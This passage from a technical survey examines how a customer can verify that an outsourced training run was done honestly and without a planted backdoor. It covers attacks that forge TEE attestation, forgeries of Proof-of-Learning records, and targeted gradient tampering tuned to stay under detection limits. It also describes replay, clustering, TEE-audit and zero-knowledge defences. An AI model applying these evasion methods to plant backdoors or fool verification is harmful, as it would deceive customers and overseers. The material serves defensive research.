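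With that key, an attacker can sign a report stating that any software is running in a genuine Intel TEE, even on a computer with no protection. The researchers also passed the GPU check. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran jobs outside any TEE while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing. On AMD's newest server chips, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop software attacks of this type.

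A forged report is a serious threat to a training run because the customer responds to it by handing over its keys. The attacker can wait for one of the run's frequent restarts, send the job to an unprotected machine, and use a forged report to get the key to the latest checkpoint, all without having to read the weights out of a sealed GPU.

AMD and Intel both replied in October 2025 that their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory.

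The companies had always documented this exclusion, so they haven't broken a promise, but it removes much of the protection a customer might hope to buy. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, and that the design guards against it as the hypervisor's operator but relies on it as the building's owner. A TEE can protect the hospital from an administrator at a keyboard, or from another tenant who breaks into the hypervisor. It offers much less protection if the cloud company sends a technician to the server.

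Habryka and his critics could not settle this question when they argued over whether Anthropic's suppliers could take its weights. TEE.fail supports Habryka's view that someone with free access to the hardware can defeat its protections, at least for Intel and AMD confidential machines. It does not show whether a large cloud company would try.

The equipment has since become cheaper and easier to hide. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that uses $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. Earlier devices for this type of memory had to slow the memory down, which a careful customer might have noticed, but this one works at full speed. After installing it, the attacker can do everything else through software.

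DDRop makes memory discard chosen updates, so the old contents stay in place. Intel's and AMD's chips can't detect the old data because it still decrypts correctly. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to start a virtual machine with software of their choice and give it the fingerprint of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report containing the false fingerprint. Under Intel's default memory setting, they could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore its original state, all without changing its attestation.

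De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get the brief access needed, including technicians, contractors and anyone who handles the server in transit. They add that a government could compel access. A provider that has made itself unable to read its customers' memory could therefore still be ordered to let someone else install the device.

### Attacks that need no visit

Physical attacks are visible in principle, and a provider can use locks and cameras to guard against its own staff. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, that needed only software. It obtained the secret from which the processors derive their attestation keys.

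AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not matter once the customer insisted on new firmware. In simplified form, the signing key for firmware version v depends on

kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

where s is a secret seed stored in the chip and H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ means applying a hash function 255 − v times. The value for version 10 is the seed hashed 245 times, and for version 11 it is the seed hashed 244 times. Someone who breaks into version 11 can calculate the value for version 10 with one more hash, but can't go backwards to version 12. A report that shows current firmware should therefore be impossible to fake with a key stolen from an older version.

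Anyone who has the seed itself can derive every version's key and so forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet. Shen and Qin first used a known flaw in Milan's start-up process to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that the chip prevented software from reading the stored seed but didn't properly prevent changes to it. They used this gap, which they named BadFuse, to recover the seed.

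AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced the versioned keys to keep customers safe from old flaws, and BadFuse defeats them. The attack requires control over the server and its firmware, which a cloud operator has. Customers can protect themselves by rejecting any report whose signatures lead to AMD's key for the Milan family. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

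Software attacks on SEV-SNP have continued. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described one that interferes while the security processor is setting up its table of who owns which memory. The attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to another device, so the set-up appears to succeed but the real table is never ready. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. AMD can't class this attack or BadFuse as physical, and SEV-SNP is supposed to guard against an untrustworthy hypervisor.

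Chip makers can fix many such flaws with firmware updates, and a customer who demands recent firmware and recent chips is much better protected than one who accepts any valid report. Still, researchers keep finding new flaws. A customer whose data must stay secret for years must also consider that an attacker could use a flaw long before anyone publishes it.

### Proving where the machine is

An attestation report identifies the chip but not the building it is in. A small reseller could run GPUs advertised as confidential from a garage, with an interposer on every server, and its reports would look like those of a large cloud company.

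Rezabek and colleagues propose a way to add the missing information. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that keeps a signed record of what the machine loaded at start-up. In their scheme, the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The customer receives one report from the TEE, which can be traced to Intel, and another from the TPM, which can be traced to the cloud company. The scheme checks that both describe the same software on the same physical machine, so an attacker can't combine a genuine TPM report from a Google data centre with a TEE report from somewhere else. They built it on Intel machines at Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the records of later-loaded software that the comparison needs.

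A simpler version would use the identification number that every Intel processor already has. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud companies publish lists of their processors' numbers for customers to check. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors in response to TEE.fail.

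Such a proof would help a hospital that buys through a reseller, or that wants to be sure its job hasn't moved to an unknown site. It doesn't help against the cloud company itself. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre's owner as trusted because an attack would damage its reputation, much as Hodak argued about Anthropic's suppliers. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary customer of a large provider, but less reassuring for an AI laboratory whose supplier is also a competitor, or for anyone worried about a government order.

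### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Two cryptographic methods don't require trusting the chip. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts its reports and the provider does arithmetic directly on the encrypted numbers. The resulting weights are also encrypted, and only the hospital can decrypt them. With multi-party computation, the hospital splits each number into random-looking shares and sends them to different companies. With two companies, for example, the number 7 might be split into 52 and −45. The companies can train a model together by exchanging messages, and neither learns anything unless they pool their shares. An interposer would be useless against homomorphic encryption, because the provider's machine never holds readable data.

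Both methods are far too slow for large models. Homomorphic encryption commonly makes a calculation thousands of times slower or worse, and it handles additions and multiplications much better than the other functions neural networks use. Multi-party computation is faster but needs a great deal of communication. In 2022 Watson, Wagh and Popa used GPUs to speed it up in a system called Piranha, and trained an image classifier in a little over a day. A GPU can typically do a job of that size in under an hour without the protection. The 13% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured is small by comparison, which is why companies that want to protect a training run today mostly choose TEEs despite their security record. Basic homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation, so a provider could skip steps to save money.

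## Can the customer check the training by repeating parts of it?

A customer can catch skipped or altered training steps by repeating some of them. Training is a calculation, so anyone who has the same starting weights, data and settings should get roughly the same result. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and a hospital that could do that on its own machines would have little reason to outsource. But it might be able to repeat a twentieth of the run on machines it trusts.

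This requires checkpoints, so it suits rented machines and managed services. Customers who tune a proprietary model need a different kind of audit.

### Commitment, selection and replay

The provider trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, say every 100 steps. After training, it sends the customer a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the checkpoints that would reveal any later change to them. The customer picks some intervals at random only after receiving the commitment. The customer or an auditor then replays each chosen interval by loading the checkpoint at its start, repeating the 100 steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

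The commitment is usually the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider hashes every checkpoint, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any checkpoint would change the root. With 1,000 checkpoints, the provider can later prove that a particular one was in the tree by sending it with ten hashes, which take up 320 bytes. Hashing is quick compared with training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing a model of 8 billion weights and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds.

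The provider must commit before it learns which intervals will be checked. Otherwise, it could train honestly in those intervals and make up the rest. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by calculating the selection from the provider's commitment and a public random number that becomes available only after the commitment is posted.

The checkpoints must also form a chain. In OVIG, each interval starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, the first checkpoint must match the model the customer specified, and the last must match the model the provider delivers. Otherwise the provider could show the auditor an honest run and deliver a different model. If the provider plants a backdoor by editing the finished weights, the edit must show up in the chain, most likely as a mismatch in the last interval.

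To replay a training step, the customer needs everything that went into it, including the order of the examples, the learning rate, the random numbers and the optimiser state. The customer should fix the settings in advance and, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested, the random numbers too.

Like a valid attestation report, a successful replay doesn't rule out poisoned examples in the customer's own dataset.

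### How many intervals to check

Suppose a run has N intervals, the provider has tampered with b of them, and the customer checks q at random. If a replay always exposes tampering, the chance of catching at least one bad interval is

P = 1 − C(N − b, q) / C(N, q)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that every interval the customer picks is an honest one.

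If the provider tampered with 10 of 1,000 intervals and the customer checks 100, P is about 65%. If the provider tampered with only one interval, P is 10%. The table gives the results for other numbers of checks.

| Bad intervals out of 1,000 | 10 checks | 100 checks | 260 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 95% |
| 200 | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row describes a provider that skips the last fifth of the training to save money. The provider has to fake 200 intervals, so even ten checks will probably catch it. Spot checks are much less effective against someone who needs to change only one interval. To have a 95% chance of catching that person, the hospital would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 intervals.

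An attacker may not be able to plant a lasting backdoor in one interval, though. In their 2025 paper on replicated training, Jia and colleagues point out that models tend to forget a backdoor if the attacker doesn't keep reinforcing it, so a change made early may disappear by the end. The last few intervals are therefore the most dangerous, and the hospital could always replay those in addition to its random selection. If it sends the job out in pieces, it can also avoid telling the provider which piece is last.

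Checking more intervals also produces more false alarms. If one honest interval in 1,000 fails by accident, a customer who checks 100 intervals will wrongly accuse about one honest provider in ten. So the comparison has to be strict enough to expose tampering but loose enough that an honest run almost never fails. The first well-known replay scheme had trouble with this.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

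Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly wanted to help a developer prove that it had trained a model that someone else had stolen, although they also had outsourced training in mind. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, fingerprints of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats k steps, and accepts the result if

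d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the developer's next checkpoint, d is a measure of the distance between them, and δ is a tolerance that allows for small differences between machines.

To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes to the weights in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps, while a forger would have to make a large jump somewhere to arrive at the stolen model. They tried several ways of forging a record and concluded that forging one took at least as much computation as training the model.

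Later work overturned that conclusion. Another team published a forgery that required less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this forgery worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were, and then presented forgeries without this limitation. All seven researchers who proposed the original scheme co-wrote the 2022 paper.

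One of their attacks exploits the tolerance, δ. The forger has the stolen weights but no training record. It draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen ones and places checkpoints along the line, each less than δ from the last. The fake record gives a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier replays an interval, the weights hardly move, so they end up within δ of the next checkpoint. The forger doesn't need to train anything, and the data in the record can be random. The attack worked even when the verifier checked every interval. Lowering δ far enough to stop it could make honest records fail too.

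The other attack exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest changes. If the verifier checks five changes per pass, the forger makes five genuine updates with a high learning rate and invents the rest. In the experiments, the verifier always picked the five genuine ones. Selecting the updates to check at random after the commitment removes this weakness.

A customer who outsources training is in a better position than someone judging an ownership dispute. The hospital sets the learning rate, so a record with a rate near zero would be an obvious breach. But any tolerance for differences between the record and the repeated training still leaves room for deliberate changes. Fang and colleagues suggested allowing only differences smaller than the update, which defeated all the attacks known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop other attacks.

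### Why honest replays differ

Different GPUs can get slightly different answers to the same sum, because they store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. If every machine got identical results, the customer could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how the order of addition can change the result, using 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts by adding −65,504 and 1, the exact sum is −65,503, which the format can't represent. The computer rounds this to −65,504, so adding 65,504 gives 0.

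Training a model involves enormous numbers of sums like this, mostly in matrix multiplication. A GPU divides the work among many small processing units and then combines their partial results. Different types of GPU have different numbers of units and different amounts of fast memory, so they divide the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. The circuits that multiply matrices also differ between generations. Badash and colleagues give this calculation:

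65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. They report that an NVIDIA A100 gave 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S gave 0.

Even an error this small changes the gradient slightly, which changes the weights and every later step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of GPU. They used the same software and random numbers and turned on the settings meant to make results repeatable, but the weights still drifted further apart as training went on. The finished models can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers to individual questions.

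But when Srivastava and colleagues repeated a run on the same type of GPU, the results were identical. So the hospital's simplest option is to replay the training on the type of GPU the provider used, with the same software and settings. This may be harder for a run spread over many GPUs, because the way the machines combine their gradients also affects the order of addition. The researchers left such training for later work.

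### Three ways to get an exact match

If the auditor can't get the same type of GPU, one solution is to **fix the order of addition**. Arun and colleagues' RepOps library makes different GPUs do each calculation in the same order, so they get identical results. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and made training a Llama model with about a billion weights take around 60% longer.

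Exactly reproducible results let a customer with very little computing power settle a dispute between providers. In Verde, the customer has two providers train the same model and accepts the result if their final hashes match. If they don't match, each provider sends hashes of several checkpoints, and the customer finds the first one on which they disagree. The providers rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat the process until they narrow the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, the reruns add less than 6% to each provider's work.

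The providers then send hashes for each operation in the disputed step. The customer finds the first operation where the providers had the same inputs but got different outputs, and repeats it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer is certain to get the right result if at least one provider is honest, but it has to pay for the training at least twice. If both providers are dishonest and return the same wrong model, the customer won't detect the error, because the check only starts when their results differ. Most of the Verde team works for Gensyn, which needs a method like this because it is building a network of untrusted GPUs.

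Srivastava and colleagues instead have the provider **record its rounding**. The provider calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer, which usually removes small differences between GPUs. Occasionally a value falls almost exactly between two possible results, and the provider's GPU rounds it one way while the auditor's rounds it the other. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

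With this method, the provider and the auditor got identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The provider's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback is the size of the log, which took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, so a run of 100,000 steps would need about 2 terabytes. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 values per step.

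A dishonest provider could steer the model through its rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because it could only select among models that the specified training might have produced. They say the question needs more study.

Badash and colleagues try to **reproduce the hardware's arithmetic**, so the provider doesn't have to change anything. NVIDIA doesn't publish every detail of how its matrix circuits add numbers, so the researchers worked out the missing details by testing the circuits with carefully chosen inputs. The A100's generation adds eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight. The later H100's generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Their program imitates these steps on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the GPUs' exactly on 100,000 random multiplications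 of small matrices.

| Method | What the provider has to change | Reported cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Use a special library | Training takes about 60% longer | Language model, about 1 billion weights |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Use higher precision and keep a log | Training takes 20–40% longer, plus storage | Language model, 117 million weights |
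| Reproduced arithmetic (Badash and colleagues) | Nothing, but it must reveal the type of GPU | None for the provider, but the replay is slow | Single matrix multiplications |

Reproducing the arithmetic would be the most convenient option for the provider, but it's the furthest from practical use. Badash and colleagues haven't yet used it to replay the training of a whole model, and they would also have to work out how the software carries out more complex operations, such as the attention layers in language models.

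### Comparing several clouds

A customer without its own machines can have other cloud providers replay parts of the training. RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues, divides the training into short runs and has one provider do all of them. The customer chooses a few runs at random, sends the same starting weights and instructions to several other providers, and compares the models they return.

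The providers don't have to get identical results. RTTD assumes that honestly trained models will be similar, while a model with a backdoor will differ more because it has learned an extra task. The customer measures the difference between every pair of models and looks for the tightest cluster of differences, which should come from pairs of honestly trained models. A statistical test then shows whether the main provider's model belongs with them.

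Comparing the weights directly was a poor way to measure the difference, because an attacker could hide by using a low learning rate. Jia and colleagues instead used a measure called Zest, which compares how models behave by covering parts of some sample images and recording how each model's answers change. In the experiments, attackers who knew about Zest, and even which samples it would use, still couldn't make their models look honest.

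In the main tests, RTTD correctly classified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) across 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. The detailed results show that it caught all the malicious servers and wrongly accused one honest one, although the paper's abstract describes 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified. The servers were the researchers' own machines, and most of the models were small image classifiers.

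The method assumes that the providers don't collude and that dishonest ones don't plant the same backdoor. The customer also has to know roughly what share of the providers is honest. In the tests, the method needed about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy, however many there were in total. Jia and colleagues got good results with fewer by using a different statistical test, but its cut-off was arbitrary and might not work elsewhere.

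The amount of extra computation depends on how much of the training the customer repeats. One training job had 45 short runs. Repeating five of them at each of seven extra providers would add 78% to the computation but have only an 11% chance of catching an attacker who tampered with a single run. The hospital would also have to give its radiology reports to eight companies instead of one, and it might worry more about that than about the backdoor.

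### Comparing gradients

OVIG accepts small differences, as Proof-of-Learning does, but it compares gradients instead of weights. After replaying an interval, the auditors compute gradients on the same batch for their own weights and the provider's checkpoint, then compare the two gradients. Su and colleagues chose gradients because the update rule can shrink the effect of tampering before it reaches the weights, for instance when the learning rate is low.

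The researchers set the limit by experiment. Before the provider starts, someone trains honestly for a short time and replays that training on several types of GPU, recording the largest difference for each weight. The researchers used ten types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They sorted the differences by size and set separate limits at many points in the distribution, so that averaging can't hide a large change to a few weights. For actual use, they multiplied all the limits by three.

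Su and colleagues tested four ways of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, using lower precision, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every interval with cheating and none of the honest ones. In the intervals with cheating, the differences averaged at least 700 times the limit.

They also designed a more careful attack, in which the provider adds a small push to the gradient so that the model will give wrong answers to chosen inputs. The provider knows the check's rule and makes the push as large as it can without failing. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights.

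| Check the attacker had to pass | Chosen answers that the attacker changed |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Whether the model has memorised its recent training examples | 86% |
| RTTD | 64% |
| Distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, at every step | 0% |
| OVIG at every step | 0% |

Comparing weights worked less well over longer intervals. When the replays covered 2,000 steps, the attack on Qwen3-4B always got past the weight comparison but still never got past OVIG. For an image classifier, comparing weights failed 60% of the time even when the replays covered a single step.

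These results show that earlier methods can miss small, targeted changes, but the comparison with RTTD isn't entirely fair. Su and colleagues designed both the attack and their own seven-server version of RTTD. Jia and colleagues had said that Zest works only for classification and that text-generating models would need a different measure. They had also built RTTD to find backdoors, but this attack changed the answers to individual inputs.

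OVIG would add 14.3% to the computation in a million-step run in which the provider trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. This projection assumes that five auditors check 5% of the intervals, each 2,000 steps long, and it excludes the computation needed to set the limits. Using such long intervals instead of single steps would reduce the storage the provider needs for checkpoints about 2,000-fold, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

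The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the auditors open. In this run they would open 25 out of 500, so they would miss a provider that tampered with a single interval 95% of the time. Su and colleagues make up for this with a fine. The provider pays a deposit before it starts and loses it if any check fails. To make cheating unprofitable, the deposit has to be larger than

(S + (1 − p)V) / (p − f) − R

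where S is what the provider saves by cheating, V is any other benefit it gets from cheating successfully, p is the chance of detection, f is the chance of failing an honest provider, and R is the fee for the job. In their example, which was about saving money, a deposit of $493 was enough. But suppose a backdoor in the hospital's model were worth $1 million to an attacker who had to tamper with only one interval. With a 5% chance of detection and their figure of 0.5% for false alarms, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. A fine can discourage a provider from cutting corners, but it may not stop someone who badly wants the backdoor.

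False alarms could also be more common than that if the customer reuses limits set on a different dataset. When Su and colleagues did this, OVIG rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, 25 checks would wrongly fail about a quarter of honest providers, so a customer with unusual data should set new limits.

OVIG covers only changes large enough to push the gradients past the limit, and it excludes attacks aimed directly at the optimiser's state. Excluding these attacks leaves a significant gap for models trained with Adam, because someone who altered Adam's running averages could affect many later steps. The projected run used a simpler optimiser that doesn't keep running averages.

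OVIG also requires most of the auditors to be honest, and it doesn't keep the training data private from them. If the hospital used it, people outside both the hospital and the provider could read the patients' reports.

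## Can a provider prove honest training without revealing the model?

If the hospital tunes a proprietary model through an API, it can't replay the training, because the provider won't share the checkpoints. It can still learn a little by querying the tuned model. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, vTune, in which the customer puts its own backdoor into the training file and later checks whether the tuned model has it. For example, the hospital might teach the model to give a fixed reply to a nonsense phrase. This check would expose a provider that skipped the training and returned the base model, but not one that trained on only half the reports or added a second backdoor.

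Anything more requires evidence about weights that the hospital isn't allowed to see. The provider could let a trusted execution environment (TEE) inspect the weights and report the result, or publish a mathematical proof.

### Auditing a block at a time

Jin and colleagues take the first approach in a system called AFTUNE. Large models don't fit inside a TEE on the provider's premises, which rules out the simplest design, replaying whole training steps there. The TEE in their tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of an 8-billion-weight model fill that without leaving room for the gradients or optimiser state. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps.

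The provider publishes a hash of its base model before it signs up any customers. The hospital hashes its own data and agrees the training settings. The provider then trains on ordinary GPUs. At each boundary between blocks of layers, it stores the activations passing forward and the gradients passing backward. It also stores the weights and optimiser state between groups of training steps. It keeps these records and sends the hospital only their hashes.

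The hospital should wait until training is over to pick some blocks to audit, because a provider that watches early audits may be able to guess which blocks are safe to tamper with. For each chosen block, the TEE loads the stored records, compares them with the hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree to within rounding error. It tells the hospital only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret.

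The provider makes the records used in each check, but the hospital can still catch invented ones because each block's inputs are other blocks' outputs. A block's activations come from the layers below, its gradients from the layers above, and its starting weights from earlier steps. These inputs trace back to the published base model and the hospital's own data. If the provider invents a number, the records for at least one block will be inconsistent, and that block will fail if the hospital picks it.

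The table gives the cost of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, which takes 128 steps.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Stored records | TEE time per block checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

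These runs used a simple optimiser. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the extra time for Llama with the middle block size rose from 21% to 33%.

With that block size, the Llama run has roughly 140 blocks. Checking 5% of them takes about six minutes of TEE time, plus up to 15 seconds per block for the provider to rebuild any weights it didn't store. Checking all of them would take nearly two hours, for a training run that lasted 76 seconds. The hospital might accept that for a small job, especially since several TEEs can work at once. At the same rates, a run of 10,000 steps would need 11 terabytes of storage and about 150 hours of TEE time for a full audit.

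Like replaying random intervals, a partial audit is likely to catch widespread cheating but can miss a small change. If the provider skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If it changes a tenth of the weights during one step, the change may affect only one block, and the hospital has to check half the blocks for an even chance of finding it. Swapped data is easier to catch because it enters at the bottom layers. When a tenth of the examples were false, checking 20% of all blocks at random caught the swap 36% of the time. Checking 10% of all blocks, chosen only from those where data enters, caught it 98% of the time, but this covered nearly every such block.

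Jin and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor could hide within the rounding error that the TEE allows. They used two published methods to edit four layers of the Llama model, and the affected blocks differed far too much from an honest calculation to pass.

AFTUNE can audit the model's answers in a similar way, which matters because a provider could tune the right model and then serve a cheaper one. For Llama, this made each answer 4% to 14% slower. The provider has to calculate with 32-bit numbers, though, because with the usual 16-bit ones, rounding errors were about as large as the changes needed to alter an answer.

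The scheme depends on a TEE in the provider's building. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE, but the provider being checked also hosts it. They tested AFTUNE on Intel hardware, and a provider that had extracted an Intel machine's signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could sign a passing result for every block the hospital chose.

### A signed record of every update

AFTUNE's main burden is the data it stores. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by checking a few updates during the run and keeping only small fingerprints of the rest. The method is meant to let researchers prove which data a model was trained on without publishing the data or the training method.

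To make the fingerprint, a program on the trainer's machine multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns:

r = θQ

and then hashes the result. Changing the weights by δ leaves r the same only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, such a change has to alter at least l + 1 weights in any row it touches. With 10 columns, for example, nobody can hide a change to fewer than 11 weights in a row. The multiplication is quick enough to do at every update.

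For each update, the program records fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after, along with hashes of the batch. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the result with a key it uses only once. Editing a record later breaks the chain from that point on. The program also calculates a random number from the record to determine whether to repeat the update immediately and compare the results. The trainer must commit to an update before it can know whether the program will repeat it.

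In the largest test, which trained a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two H100 GPUs, the program repeated 1% of the updates. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

At that rate, a trainer who tampers with 300 updates has about a 95% chance of being caught, but one who tampers with 10 has less than a 10% chance. Checking at this rate suits long runs in which the false data is spread over many updates. A fine-tuning job of 128 steps would need a much higher rate, which would cost more.

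The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test results. If a change doesn't show up in the fingerprint, repeating the update can reveal it only by comparing one randomly chosen weight, so a change to a dozen weights out of 2 billion would almost certainly go undetected. Liu and Sharma therefore tested whether hidden changes could do any harm. They tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen text while keeping the fingerprint unchanged, but every attempt showed up in the fingerprint. This is encouraging, but they did not try hand-edited backdoors, which need to change only a few neurons.

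The method keeps the data and the training recipe private, but whoever checks the record needs the complete starting state and the final weights. A customer who has only an endpoint therefore can't use it unless an auditor trusted by both sides examines the weights for them. It fits better if the hospital is buying a finished model from a company that will hand over the weights but not the training recipe.

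### Can the trainer forge the record?

The signatures are useful only if the trainer can't forge them. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a secure link between the training and the program that signs the records, for instance a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Such cryptographic proofs are slow, so the practical version uses **white-box cryptography**, which tries to hide secret keys inside software even from someone who can examine every part of it. This version scrambles the signing program and assumes that the trainer can't imitate it, copy out its code, or modify it without spoiling the record.

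This is a strong assumption about a program running on the trainer's own computer. The trainer can copy the program, pause it, read its memory and try again as often as it likes, and needs to succeed only once. The technique dates from a 2003 paper on hiding the key of AES, a standard cipher. In 2004, other cryptographers showed how to extract the key from that design. Liu and Sharma's program is different, so it may not have the same flaw.

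They tested the software only briefly, by asking an AI agent running Kimi K3, a language model from China, to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim that the scrambling is completely secure. The software also shares a Python session with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection against interference as "best-effort".

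The practical version therefore seems adequate for its intended use, a public leaderboard where researchers certify their own training runs, since few of them would spend months on a forgery. A cloud provider hiding a valuable backdoor has much more reason to try. Moving the signing program into a TEE would make forgery harder, but the customer would again be relying on the TEE.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

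A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the hospital that a calculation is correct while keeping the numbers in it secret. The provider commits to the weights, then writes the training step as a long list of equations that all hold only if every intermediate number is right. The hospital checks the whole list by asking random questions, which the provider will almost certainly fail to answer if any number is wrong.

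Much of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, where each result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck reduces the checking of a sum with 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. In each round the provider sends a small polynomial that is supposed to summarise the terms, and the hospital replies with a random number. The provider then has to justify the polynomial's value at that number. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the provider sends a wrong one, the chance that the random number fails to expose the difference is at most

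d / p

where p is how many values the random number can take. Many systems use a p of around 2²⁵⁶, so for a polynomial of degree 2 the chance is practically zero. A hash function can stand in for the hospital's random replies, so that the provider sends a single file which anyone can check. Sums don't cover functions such as exponentials. For those, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed beforehand.

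Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. Proof systems often calculate with numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every activation and gradient. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

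Progress has still been quick. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks, and it handled about 10 million weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, an image classifier. In Xia and colleagues' survey, the largest model reported for a proof about training has 13 billion weights.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
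|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | Each fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights, training only an adapter | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, for the parts measured |

VeriLoRA takes 249 seconds to prove each training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step takes to run. Proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days on one GPU, which a hospital might tolerate for a model it plans to use for years. Proving 100,000 steps would take more than nine months. VeriLoRA also leaves the base model fixed and trains only a small adapter, so it is still far from proving the training of a large model from scratch.

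According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is part of what the hospital checks. A company that regards its procedure as a trade secret may refuse to provide such proofs. The systems Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model's numbers to integers first, so the proof covers that version of the calculation, not ordinary training with decimals.

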